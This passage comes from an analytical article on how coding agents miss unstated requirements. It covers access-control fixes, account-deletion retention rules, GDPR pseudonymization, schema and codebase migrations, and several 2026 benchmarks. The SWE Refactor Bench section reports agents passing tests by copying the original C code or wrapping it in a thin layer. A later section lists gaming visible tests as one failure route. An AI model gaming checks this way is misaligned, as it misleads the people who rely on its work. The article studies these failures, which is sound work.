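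Access to other files helped for a different reason. In XWiki, a system for shared documents, a patch had to check whether an administrator had disabled a user's account. One model tested a property called `disabled`, which doesn't exist. XWiki uses a property called `active` instead, which is defined in a file the model hadn't seen.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 has a corrected secure score of 14.5% on the SusVibes leaderboard, compared with 79.0% on BAC-Bench. The tasks differ in many ways, and rebuilding a feature is more work than adding a check. Still, a gap this large suggests that agents can often enforce an access rule when someone describes the violation, but are much less likely to think of the rule themselves.

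### Four ways to get a check wrong

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed patches along four dimensions, according to what was wrong with the check. The table applies these dimensions to the invoice endpoint. The percentages are shares of all patches that could be applied and built, and one patch can fail in several ways.

| Dimension | Example of a failure | All set-ups | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
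| Position: where the check is | The page hides the link to Alice's invoice, but the endpoint still returns it | 6.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Coverage: how many operations it protects | Bob can't view the invoice but can still delete it | 10.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Mechanism: how the code carries it out | The check compares Bob with an owner field that doesn't exist | 18.2% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Content: whom it lets through | Any employee can open the invoice, though only the accounts team should | 23.4% | 14.3% | 11.4% |

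The models usually found the right place for a check but often got the policy wrong, which was the most common problem. This is understandable, because most applications have no written policy and the developer has to infer it from the broken code.

A language model assigned these labels. Three doctoral students labelled a sample of 108 patches without seeing the model's labels, and their majority label matched the model's 96% of the time. The researchers assumed that patches which passed both tests were correct in all four respects.

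Of the 810 patches that failed at least one test, 588 passed the functional test but left the security hole open, 169 closed the hole but blocked legitimate users, and 53 failed both tests. A firm that ran only the functional test would have accepted 2,513 of the study's patches, 23% of which left the hole open. If it ran only the exploit test, about 8% of the patches it accepted would have blocked legitimate users. These figures combine results from strong agents and weak single replies, so they don't predict how any particular agent would perform.

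Incomplete coverage was a problem in 46% of the patches that failed to fix the vulnerability, but in only 9% of those that blocked legitimate users. Developers who add a check to one operation can easily forget that the same data is reachable through another.

### The maintainers' own mistakes

People also get these rules wrong. Six of the 46 official fixes had defects, and five of those six failed at least one of the benchmark's tests.

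One vulnerability in OpenEMR let patients open other patients' appointments. The official fix searched a list of the patient's own appointments for the requested one. The search function returned the appointment's position in the list, but the code treated position 0 as "not found", so patients could be locked out of the first appointment on their own list. The bug lasted for nearly two years. Another fix in the same system used the wrong internal name for the permission to prescribe drugs, which stopped doctors from writing prescriptions. A user complained, and the maintainers corrected it the next day.

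These two mistakes denied access to people who should have had it, but a mistake that wrongly grants access can stay hidden for much longer. In Apache InLong, a system for moving data between databases, users could delete data sources that belonged to other people. The maintainers added checks to the functions that delete, stop and restart a source, but missed a similar function called `forceDelete`, which stayed unprotected for more than three years. The researchers discovered the hole because several models protected `forceDelete` too, without being asked.

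The official InLong fix broke an access rule but still passed both of the benchmark's tests, because the exploit test covered only the attack in the original report. The models' patches were better than the official fix, on which the benchmark was based, but neither test could detect the difference.

### One deletion request, three policies

Retention rules are harder to test than most access rules because they have more possible outcomes. Under most access rules, a program either allows or denies a request. When a customer asks a firm to delete an account, the program may have to delete some records, keep others, keep some in an altered form, or postpone the whole request.

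Veit's task ASVS-PRIVACY-0001 includes all four. The existing function deletes a user's main record but leaves activity logs and files behind. The task is to complete the deletion. Veit supplies a privacy policy, a legal hold procedure and a retention policy, and the prompt warns that their requirements may conflict. (A legal hold is an order to preserve everything that might be evidence in a dispute.)

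The three hidden checks test these documented requirements:

1. The program must not delete an account under legal hold. It must put the request in a queue with the status "held".
2. Financial transactions must stay for seven years in anonymized form.
3. Activity logs must also stay, with a hash in place of the user's ID.

A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, and it is hard to work out the data from the hash.

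When a customer asks a firm to delete her account, what the firm should do depends on whether she is involved in a lawsuit.

| Record | No legal hold | Legal hold |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's user record | Delete | Keep |
| Her files | Delete | Keep |
| Her financial transactions | Anonymize and keep for seven years | Keep unchanged |
| Her activity logs | Replace 4821 with a hash and keep | Keep unchanged |
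| Her deletion request | Complete | Queue as "held" |

A correct function would look roughly like this:

```
def delete_account(user):
    if under_legal_hold(user):
        queue_request(user, status = "held")
        return
    transactions.anonymize(user, keep_for = "7 years")
    activity_logs.replace_id(user, hash(user.id))
    files.delete(user)
    users.delete(user)
```

The function has to check for a legal hold before it anonymizes the logs, because anonymizing logs that are under a hold would damage the evidence. The documents also contradict the most natural reading of the task. The task describes the leftover logs as part of the bug, and a programmer would normally fix that by deleting them.

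The seven-year rule is hard to check fully. A hidden check that runs right after the deletion can confirm that the transactions still exist. To find out whether they would be kept for seven years and then deleted, the evaluator would have to look for a stored expiry date or move the program's clock forward.

Veit ran three Claude models on the task. All nine patches passed the visible tests.

| Model | Legal hold | Transactions kept | Logs kept | Full passes |
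|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Every model obeyed the legal hold every time, but Sonnet 4 deleted the transactions and the logs in all four runs, even though it had cited the retention rules.

Opus 4's results imply that one of its three patches failed both retention checks and the other two passed both, so the checks on transactions and logs gave the same result in all nine runs. Although they are separate requirements, both seem to have measured here whether the model understood that deleting an account can mean keeping some records without the person's identity. Veit's explanation is that rules that limit the requested change are the hardest to follow.

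Veit also ran this task without the documents, but he used a faulty version of the tests and had not repeated the run before publishing. It's therefore unclear how much Haiku and Opus relied on the documents.

### Did the smallest model really do best?

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models. Since Haiku passed, Sonnet failed and Opus mostly passed, Veit concludes that the task shows "non-monotonic scaling", meaning that performance doesn't rise steadily with model size. He suggests that more capable models may overthink conflicting requirements.

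His data can't support this. The Haiku model was Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 date from May 2025. Haiku was therefore newer as well as smaller, and five months of better training could easily explain its success. Only Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are from the same generation, and the larger of the two did better. Running Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the task would be a much fairer test of size.

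The numbers are also too small to compare the models reliably. Haiku passed both of its runs and Sonnet failed all four. If the two models were equally good and two of the six runs happened to pass, the chance that both would be Haiku's is 1 in 15, or about 7%. Chance could plausibly explain the pattern, especially since Veit noticed it after looking at 17 tasks. The difference between Haiku and Opus is a single failed run. Haiku didn't attempt any of the other 16 tasks, so nobody knows how it would have done on them.

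In Veit's other example, a task called FORGOT, Opus 4 passed two of three runs and Sonnet 4 passed all three. Even if the models were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that the one failure was Opus's.

The results show that Sonnet 4 had a real problem with this task as Veit presented it, but they provide very little evidence about whether larger models are worse at following retention rules.

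### A hash is not anonymous

The third check requires a hash in place of the user's ID and calls the result anonymized. European law uses the word more strictly.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, which no longer relates to an identifiable person. Article 4(5) defines pseudonymization, which is weaker than anonymization, as processing after which data can't be attributed to a particular person without additional information that is kept separately. Under Recital 26, pseudonymized data is still personal data if somebody could use that additional information to identify the person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

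A plain hash of a user ID usually fails this test. If the firm numbers its customers from 1 to 1,000,000, anyone who knows the method can hash all million numbers on a laptop within seconds, find the one that matches, and learn that the logs belong to customer 4821. If an old email, backup or support ticket links that number to Maria, they also learn her name. In a 2014 opinion on anonymization techniques, the EU's data protection authorities listed hashing as pseudonymization for much the same reason.

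Adding a long secret value before hashing and then destroying the secret would prevent this attack. But all of Maria's log entries would still share one label, and they might contain her IP address or the title of a document with her name in it. Whether the logs are anonymous depends on everything in them, not only on the user ID field.

A patch can pass the hidden check and still leave personal data in the logs. The check correctly tests the firm's written policy, which requires user IDs to be hashed. But if the firm has European customers, its operational contract also includes the GDPR, and passing every test doesn't show that the patch complies with it. A check that requires a hash might even reject a better patch, such as one that removes the user ID entirely.

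This also affects how bad Sonnet 4's two failures are, though Veit's scoring counts them equally. The GDPR's exceptions for legal duties and legal claims can cover the financial records and the legal hold, so deleting the transactions was plainly wrong. No such exception obviously covers ordinary activity logs. Deleting them broke the firm's policy, but for Maria it was the most complete answer to her request.

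An evaluator could test for real anonymization by trying to undo it. After the deletion, the check would hash every known user ID, search the logs for a match, and then search for Maria's name and email address. The policy would have to change first, because a patch that followed its current wording would fail the check.

### Keeping data for too long

The direct evidence on retention is much thinner than the evidence on access control. It consists of one task and nine runs, on models that are now old. Retention rules can require a program to keep data or to delete it, and the evidence covers only one of these.

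Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, covered data retention as part of a study of 1,114 open-source Android apps. They identified ten situations in which developers handle more personal data than they need. One is keeping data after the app has stopped using it. For example, an app might store a user's recent searches without setting a date for deleting them. An ordinary test would confirm that the searches are stored but wouldn't detect that they are never deleted.

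They then gave 30 programming tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the coding tool Cursor. Each produced between 46 and 59 risky pieces of code. These totals also include problems such as asking for unnecessary permissions and writing passwords to logs, so they are not a failure rate for retention. The study also didn't use hidden checks like Veit's.

When Liao and Xing added their own coding guidelines to the prompt, the number of risky pieces fell to zero for every model. The guidelines probably worked better than the hints in SusVibes because they described what to write, such as an expiry date for stored data, while the hints only named a type of mistake. The test was also easier, since Liao and Xing wrote the guidelines and decided what counted as risky.

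## Migrations of data, dependencies and whole codebases

Programmers use "migration" for three different jobs. A schema migration changes stored data or the structure that holds it, such as the columns of a database table. A dependency upgrade moves a project to a newer version of a library that somebody else maintains. A codebase migration moves a whole program to another technology, for example from C to Rust. In each case the request describes the change, but most of the operational contract concerns what should stay the same.

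| Job | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Schema migration | The structure or format of the data | Every record and its meaning, and the working of every program that uses the records |
| Dependency upgrade | The library's version and the code that calls it | What the project does for its own users, except where they accept a change in the library |
| Codebase migration | The language, framework, platform or build tools | Everything that users and other programs can observe |

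### Renaming a column

Suppose the subscription firm keeps each customer's address in a column called `email`. It plans to add a separate address for support messages, so a developer asks an agent to rename the column to `billing_email`. The agent changes the name throughout the code and adds a one-line migration:

```
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN email TO billing_email;
```

The visible tests create an empty database, run the migration and start the new program. They then add a customer, read the address back and pass. Because the tests include no old data and don't run the old program, they can't catch problems with either.

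The firm runs its program on ten servers and updates them one at a time to keep the site up. If the migration runs first, servers still on the old version get an error when they query the `email` column, which no longer exists. If the migration runs last, servers on the new version fail until it runs.

Reversing the migration is also difficult. Suppose the firm finds a serious bug an hour later and wants to restore the old version, which needs the old column. Renaming the column back would keep the addresses but break every server that still runs the new version. Restoring the backup from before the migration would delete the records of every customer who joined during that hour. And if the new version has stored values that the old one can't handle, such as two addresses in one field, renaming the column won't help even if every server switches back at the same moment. Mashraki argues in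 *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database* that a script for reversing a migration stops being reliable once real traffic has written data under the new schema.

A firm that can close its site for a minute can still use the one-step rename. Otherwise it can make the change in stages, a method often called "expand and contract". Here version 1 is the old program, and each stage needs its own hidden check:

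| Stage | What the firm does | Hidden check |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Adds an empty `billing_email` column, then deploys version 2, which writes to both columns but still reads `email` | Version 1 can still read, add and change customers after the new column appears |
| Copy | Waits until no server runs version 1, then copies `email` into `billing_email` wherever the two differ | Every customer has the same address in both columns, including customers whom version 1 changed during the update |
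| Switch | Deploys version 3, which reads `billing_email` but still writes to both | Version 2 can read an address that version 3 has changed |
| Remove | Deploys version 4, which ignores `email`, waits until no server runs version 3, then deletes the old column | Version 4 can add customers both before and after the deletion, and every address survives |

The wait before copying is easy to overlook. Suppose Maria changes her address through a server running version 2, which updates both columns, then corrects a typo through a server running version 1, which updates only `email`. The columns now hold different addresses, but a copy that filled in only empty fields would skip her. After the switch, the firm would send her invoices to the wrong address.

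The check for the remove stage also catches a common mistake. If the database requires every customer to have an `email`, version 4 can't add new customers until the firm makes that column optional or deletes it.

An evaluator can catch the one-step rename by keeping the old version running:

```
version_1.add_customer("Maria", "maria@example.com")
run(patch.migration)
expect( version_1.address_of("Maria") == "maria@example.com" )
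```

Grading the whole staged change takes more work. The firm has to wait between stages, so no single patch can safely do everything. The evaluator has to grade a series of patches, or grade the first one and confirm that it leaves the old column alone.

A check with a few realistic customer records can still miss problems that depend on the amount of data. In one of Mashraki's illustrative scenarios, an agent adds a rule to a PostgreSQL database that no two users may share an email address. The tests pass on a table of 40 users. On the real table, the database blocks all access for 90 seconds while it scans the rows, and nobody can log in. The agent could have avoided this by building an index while the table stayed in use and then attaching the rule to that index.

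Both methods produce the same data and the same rule, so a check of the final database alone can't distinguish them. The evaluator would have to run the migration on a large table while another program reads from it, and measure how long the reads take. Mashraki is developing Atlas, a tool that warns about such migrations, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but PostgreSQL's locking does work as he describes.

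### When the old tests are out of date

Dependency bots watch for new versions of libraries and propose upgrades. Sometimes the new version breaks the project, and a developer has to repair the code before merging the upgrade. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) turns 203 such cases into a benchmark called DEPBENCH. The agent gets the project as it was before the upgrade and is told to move to the new version. The hidden checks come from tests the project's developers changed or added at the time.

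To validate each task, the researchers separated the developers' work into the upgrade, the repair and the new tests, and ran four combinations:

| Code | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Old | Pass |
| Upgrade without the repair | New | Fail |
| Upgrade with the repair | New | Pass |
| Repair without the upgrade | New | Fail |

These runs show that passing the new tests requires both the upgrade and the repair. They don't include the upgraded project with only its old tests, so DEPBENCH doesn't measure how often an upgrade breaks something that the existing tests miss. For evidence that this happens, Luo and colleagues cite other work, including a September 2026 Spotify report of an automatic upgrade that passed the company's checks and then failed in production.

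Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%), the most of the ten combinations of agent program and model. Codex with the same model solved 99. On 65 tasks, every combination failed.

Language models labelled the 1,262 failed runs, and a run could get several labels. The most common label, "incomplete migration" (36.5%), meant that the agent had updated only some of the affected code. The models also labelled 31.5% of the runs as having code that ran but behaved wrongly after the upgrade. These shares are rough because the two models that did the first round of labelling agreed only moderately.

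One of the failures shows how a visible test can mislead an agent. The database ArcadeDB uses a query engine called Gremlin. In the old version of Gremlin, adding 1 to the largest 64-bit integer returned a number, and ArcadeDB's test expected one. The new version throws an overflow error, as its upgrade guide explains, and the hidden test expects that error. In the two runs that Luo and colleagues describe, Codex and Copilot CLI failed because they added code to preserve the old behaviour.

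Their choice was understandable, because a dependency upgrade should normally preserve what a project does for its users, and some of ArcadeDB's users may have preferred the old result. The maintainers instead decided to pass the library's change on to users. The instruction to upgrade doesn't settle which behavior is right, and an agent that relies on the old test will choose the one the maintainers rejected.

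Another failure looks more like an overspecified test. A Go library for GitLab changed the type of its identifiers from `int` to `int64`. Codex and Copilot CLI used the new type when calling the library but converted the identifiers back to `int` in one of the project's internal functions. The hidden test required `int64` there too, so both patches failed. The library's migration guide, which Luo and colleagues quote, explicitly allows the conversion. On a 64-bit server, both types hold the same range of numbers. The conversion could corrupt a very large identifier on a 32-bit machine, but the failed test used an identifier of 1.

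Luo and colleagues present this case as typical of what their benchmark is meant to catch. If many of its hidden tests are this strict about internal details, the 49.3% understates the quality of the agents' work.

They also gave GPT-5.5 short, general instructions to read the library's migration guide, search the project for all affected code and rerun the tests after the last edit. Copilot CLI's total rose from 100 to 115 and Codex's from 99 to 105. The researchers wrote these instructions after studying failures on the same 203 tasks, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

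### Handing back the old program

In a codebase migration, the original program already passes every test of its behaviour. An agent could return it untouched, or copy the old code into files with new names, and get a perfect score. More behavioural tests wouldn't help, because the original would pass those too. Checking that the old technology is gone requires inspecting the code itself.

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, deal with this by grading each submission in three stages:

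1. **Migration audit.** A language model reads both versions of the code and answers questions such as whether the build still compiles any C. It judges each criterion three times, and the majority decides. Failing one criterion is enough for rejection.
2. **Behavioural tests.** The new program must reproduce every result that the researchers recorded from the original. The 20 tasks have 130,118 of these checks between them.
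3. **Agentic verification.** Six coding agents get an hour each to find a difference between the two programs. To count, a difference must come with a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

The 20 tasks use real projects, including SQLite and the compression library zlib, and give the agent between 6 and 30 hours. Eight models attempted them at various effort settings, for a total of 520 runs.

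| What the agent had to replace | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every behavioural test | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 |

Only 28 runs (5.4%) passed all three stages, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no accepted run. Claude Opus 5 did best, with five of 20 runs accepted at its most successful setting. Nine of the 28 accepted runs came from the smallest project, a file-upload server of 803 lines.

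Another 30 runs passed every behavioural test but failed the audit. Hong and colleagues describe typical ways of doing this, such as copying the C code into a new file or writing a thin layer of Rust that passes every call to the old C code.

The claim that all 30 runs skipped the migration seems too harsh for some of them. In five of the 30, the task was to move cmark, a text-formatting library, from C to Rust. These runs removed the C and met seven of the eight criteria. They failed the last one because their Rust followed the original statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, so it had little of the memory safety that usually motivates such a move. Two outside researchers judged 156 of the 520 runs, including 15 of these 30, and considered two of the 15 to be genuine migrations.

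A much larger group, 252 runs, passed the audit but changed the program's behaviour. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the behavioural tests, but only 26% passed them all. Four models moved a website from the Vue framework to React and passed 21,768 of its 21,769 tests. All four failed the same test, because the original site redirects visitors from `/` to `/#/` and the new versions didn't. The missing redirect breaks bookmarks and shared links.

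The verifiers found differences in 60 of the 88 submissions that had passed every earlier check. For example, the original go-yaml, a library that reads configuration files, accepts a comma before the fractions of a second in a date. The Zig version treated such a date as ordinary text, so existing files that contain one would change meaning.

The agents couldn't see the behavioural tests either, so the 68% rejection rate at this stage isn't a hidden-fail rate. The rejection rate also depends on which verifiers are used. The two that used Claude Opus 5 each found differences in more than half of the submissions, while each of the other four found them in about a quarter. Without the two strongest verifiers, 46 runs would have passed instead of 28.

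A single difference is enough for rejection, which is a stricter standard than many teams need. The 5.4% is best read as the share of runs that produced a near-perfect replacement, and the share that produced something useful is probably much higher.

### Rules buried in old forms

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) examines which individual rules survive a codebase migration. The researchers studied a shopping mall management system that has been in use for over two decades and is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft no longer supports. One of them, who maintains the system, went through 12 of its features and listed 331 instructions, made up of 160 rules and 171 database operations.

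Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote each feature in C#. It had the feature's old code and one session per feature, with no human feedback. Overall, it reproduced 70% of the instructions:

| Complexity of the feature | Rules reproduced | Database operations reproduced | All instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 85% | 77% | 81% |
| High | 42% | 51% | 47% |

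Six of the 100 failures were faulty implementations. In the other 94, the agent left something out, as both models did with the role restrictions in Veit's authorization task.

Alves and colleagues conclude that the agent preserved explicit rules and lost implicit ones. For example, it kept a direct check in the old program that prevents creating a consumption type if its code already exists. It lost a rule against deleting certain codes, some of which the old program loads from the database at startup. It also lost a condition, `IdMarca > 0`, that keeps invalid records out of a list of brands. A programmer could easily mistake that condition for a technical detail, especially because it is in a form's code, away from the main business rules.

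The rules' location in the old code seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the feature. The agent reproduced slightly more of the rules in medium features than in simple ones, and three of the four medium features had most of their rules in well-organised classes. But the researchers didn't count how many rules of each kind the agent kept, so their conclusion rests on examples.

Some of the omissions would cause real trouble. In the old purchasing feature, when a request needed approval from senior staff, the program emailed them and held the request until they agreed. The new version saved the request without contacting anyone or waiting for approval. In another feature, the new version created duplicate records where the old one would have updated existing records.

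The researchers compared the databases that the two versions produced, but they judged the rules by reading the code. A second engineer agreed with 149 of the 160 judgments. One disagreement was over a rule that no two mobile devices may have the same identification number. The agent had written code to check this, but the functions that add and update devices never called it. The second engineer still counted the rule as preserved. A hidden test that registered the same device twice would have shown that the rule was not enforced.

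The study covers one system and one model, which Anthropic has since replaced. The agent also spent only about five minutes on each feature, so a longer session with tests might have recovered many of the missing rules.

### Are migrations missed most often?

Agents struggle with database code even when there is no old data to preserve. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build the same web service many times while adding technical requirements, all stated in the prompt. Some combinations of agent program and model passed more than half of the test assertions without these requirements. When all the requirements applied, their pass rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Requiring a particular database lowered the pass rate most, by about 19 points for PostgreSQL and 14 for SQLite.

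Dente and colleagues also examined why two of the models failed. About 45% of the logic errors came from the data layer, where the program retrieved the wrong records or misused the software that connects it to the database. But 137 of the 157 errors came from Qwen3-Coder-Next. For the other model, MiniMax-M2.5, the data layer's share was 30%.

In Veit's study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 each passed the migration task, ASVS-MIGRATE-0001, in all three runs but never passed the authorization task, so the study doesn't support the conclusion that coding agents get migrations wrong most often. When Veit removed the documents and ran Sonnet 4 once more on the migration task, it failed all three hidden checks. The models therefore seem to have got the migration rules from the documents and followed them reliably, although a single run without documents is weak evidence.

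Another of Veit's tasks, ASVS-CRYPTO-0001, requires the program to flag encryption keys that it can't migrate, and the task's three documents conflict. Both models also passed it every time. Two tasks are too few to show that migrations are easy, and his paper doesn't explain what the hidden checks in ASVS-MIGRATE-0001 test.

The low scores in the larger studies don't show that migrations are harder than access control either. Reproducing every behaviour of SQLite on a new platform is a much bigger task than adding a role check, so the 5.4% from Hong and colleagues is weak evidence of how often an agent would miss a migration rule in an ordinary patch.

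None of the larger studies checks whether a live schema change preserves stored data. Hong and colleagues' tasks don't change a schema, and the tests in DEPBENCH check how a project behaves with a new library. Alves and colleagues kept the old database to avoid the problem, and in Dente and colleagues' experiments the program creates its own tables when it starts. A firm that wants to know how often its agent would write the one-step rename will have to test that itself, with a filled database and the old version still running.

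## Why a requirement is missed

A hidden check shows that a patch broke a rule but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause. An agent that never opened the retention policy needs help finding it, while one that read the policy and deleted the invoices anyway needs a different fix.

### Four routes to the same failure

An agent working on the account deletion function could fail a hidden check because it:

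- never found the rule, for instance because it didn't open the retention policy
- found the rule but didn't apply it
- applied the rule differently from the way the check requires, for example by counting the seven years from the day the customer joined instead of the date of the invoice
- gamed the tests, for example by deleting data only for the made-up customer that the visible tests use.

The third route includes both mistakes and defensible choices, such as the junior developer's decision to ignore a forbidden edit without throwing an error.

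An evaluator can usually tell the routes apart by reading the patch and the log of the agent's actions, and then changing one thing and running the task again:

| Route | What the log and the patch show | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Never found the rule | The text of the rule never reached the model | The failure disappears when the prompt contains the rule |
| Found it but didn't apply it | The text reached the model, but the patch has no code for the rule | The failure remains when the prompt contains the rule |
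| Applied it differently | The patch has code for the rule, but the code does something else | The failure disappears when the prompt says exactly what the check requires |
| Gamed the tests | The patch passes the visible tests through code that doesn't do the requested work | The visible tests still pass when the evaluator disables the requested feature |

The log records the text a model received but doesn't show whether the model noticed a particular rule. If a patch ignores a rule that was somewhere in 50 pages of documents, the model may have overlooked it or decided against it. Sometimes the model's own comments show which happened, as when Sonnet 4 cited the retention rules that it then broke.

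Veit put all the documents in the prompt, so none of the failures in his study happened because an agent didn't open the right file.

### Seventeen tasks by subject

Veit sorts his tasks by difficulty, but grouping them by subject makes it easier to see whether models miss some kinds of rule more than others. The middle columns show the number of runs with a full pass, and the last column comes from a separate experiment without the documents.

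| Subject | Task | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Hidden checks Sonnet 4 passed without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Tenants and roles | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| | What a token permits | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| | Requests from other websites | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Retention | Deleting user data | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | No valid result |
| Migration | Migration | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
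| Login and tokens | Login sessions | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| | Forgotten passwords | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| | Limits on repeated attempts | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| | Protecting the OAuth login (PKCE) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| | Renewing OAuth tokens | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Browser protections | Cookies | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| | Which content a page may load | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
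| | Security headers | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Encryption | Secure connections (TLS) | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| | Encryption keys | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Other | Logging | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| | Injected commands | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Altogether, Sonnet 4 got a full pass in 34 of 57 valid runs (60%) and Opus 4 in 43 of 52 (83%). The remaining runs include visible failures as well as hidden ones, since the models often broke the visible tests on the token-renewal task.

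A task's subject explains little of the difference in results between tasks. Sonnet 4 failed every run of one encryption task and passed every run of the other. Both models usually got the rules on token permissions right and always got the rules on roles wrong, though both sets of rules concern access control. Retention and migration have only one task each, so although Sonnet 4 found one of the two tasks harder, the table can't show whether agents find retention rules harder than migration rules in general.

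### Taking the documents away

A model can pass a hidden check by following the documents or by relying on prior knowledge. To separate the two, Veit removed the documents and reran Sonnet 4 once on each task with the same code, prompt and visible tests. Sonnet 4's score on the hidden checks fell on 15 of the 16 tasks with a usable result.

Without the documents, the agent passed 16 of the 48 hidden checks across the 16 tasks. So, at least in that run, a third of the checks tested rules that it could supply from general knowledge or work out from the code. It would have passed far more if it had memorised the answers during training.

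But "15 of 16" makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For most tasks, Veit compares the run without documents to a perfect score of three, which Sonnet 4 often failed to reach with the documents. On the PKCE task, for example, Sonnet 4 passed two of the three checks without documents, but passed all three in only one of four runs with them. Six of the 15 tasks have this problem.

On the other nine tasks, Sonnet 4's score with the documents was the same in every run, so a drop without them is less likely to be chance. Two of these, on login sessions and forgotten passwords, are still hard to interpret because Sonnet 4 couldn't write valid code for them without the documents, and would have failed the hidden checks even if it had known the rules. The other seven give fairly good evidence that Sonnet 4 read and used the documents.

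One of the seven is the authorization task, which also gives a clue to why the model failed. With the documents, Sonnet 4's code always returned "Not found" when a user asked for another company's project. Without them, it failed those checks too, so the model had probably learned the rule from the five principles in the design document. The rule about which fields each role may edit comes just before it in the same list, so Sonnet 4 seems to have found that rule too but not applied it.

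The TLS task is the exception among the 16, because Sonnet 4 passed two checks with the documents and two without, but not the same two. With the documents, it always left out the intermediate certificate, which links a site's own certificate to an authority that browsers trust. Without them, it included that certificate but left out OCSP stapling, a recent proof that the site's certificate is still valid. Veit suggests that the documents drew the model's attention from one requirement to another. The hints in SusVibes seem to have had a similar effect, but the TLS task was run only once without the documents. If the documents made no difference and one of the five runs included the certificate, there would be a 20% chance that it was the run without documents.

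### Do rules that oppose the request fail most often?

Veit proposes that a rule's difficulty depends on how it relates to the visible goal. The easiest rules follow a familiar pattern. Harder rules require a less obvious option, such as making users wait longer after each failed login instead of locking them out permanently. The hardest rules limit the solution in a way that conflicts with what the developer asked for.

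The idea is plausible. A developer who asks for a deletion function will usually write tests that check for deletion, so code that keeps records can look unfinished. But Veit bases the idea on just two tasks, authorization and deletion, and he proposed it after seeing the results.

Those two tasks don't support it very well. The legal hold is the rule that opposes deletion most directly, and every model obeyed it in every run. The rules that Sonnet 4 broke were milder, because they let the program delete the person's identity as long as it kept the records.

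In the authorization task, limiting which fields each role may edit doesn't interfere with stopping the leak between companies. Veit calls this limit a constraint on the fix, but almost any rule is one in that sense, including many that both models always followed.

The TLS task doesn't fit the hypothesis either. Sonnet 4 failed all four runs because it left out a certificate, and including one doesn't conflict with setting up a secure connection. So of the three tasks that Sonnet 4 never passed, only the deletion task fits it, and only partly.

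A rival explanation is how explicitly the text states what to do in the function at hand. A legal hold procedure specifies when not to delete an account, and the agent is writing the account deletion function. To apply the retention rules, the programmer also has to realise that "delete" can mean "anonymize and keep". Veit notes this contrast and calls the legal hold the explicit case. In the authorization task, the model had to combine a general principle about roles with a separate document on billing codes, and apply both to functions that the developer wanted changed for another reason.

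Veit's tasks can't decide between the two explanations, because the rule that opposes the request most directly is also stated most directly. An experiment could separate them by varying one at a time. Each rule would come in an explicit and an implicit version, and half the rules would oppose the request while the other half added to it:

| | Opposes the deletion | Adds to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
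| **Explicit** | "When deleting an account, keep its invoices." | "When deleting an account, write an entry in the audit log." |
| **Implicit** | "Invoices are tax records. Tax records stay available for seven years." | "Closing an account is an auditable event. Every auditable event has a log entry." |

If Veit is right, agents will fail more often in the left column, however the rule is worded. If explicitness matters more, they will fail more often in the bottom row. Both may matter. The code, the hidden check and the rule's place in the document should be the same for both wordings. Afterwards, the agent should answer a direct question about the rule, to confirm that it can work out the implicit version.

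With 40 different rules in each cell, each comparison would have 80 cases on each side, enough to detect a difference between pass rates of 60% and 80% about four times in five. Running the same few rules hundreds of times would be a poor substitute, because the result might depend on peculiarities of those rules.

### Giving agents the rules

If agents miss rules mainly because they don't find them, giving them the rules should solve most of the problem. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions* with a benchmark called SWE-CC. They turned the written policies of 12 open-source projects into 823 small checking programs, then ran four models in two agent programs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

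Most of the policies concern style, documentation and testing. SymPy, for example, limits the first line of a commit message (the note that describes a change) to 71 characters. Breaking such a rule rarely damages a running system, but the policies are documented requirements, and the researchers recorded whether the agents read them.

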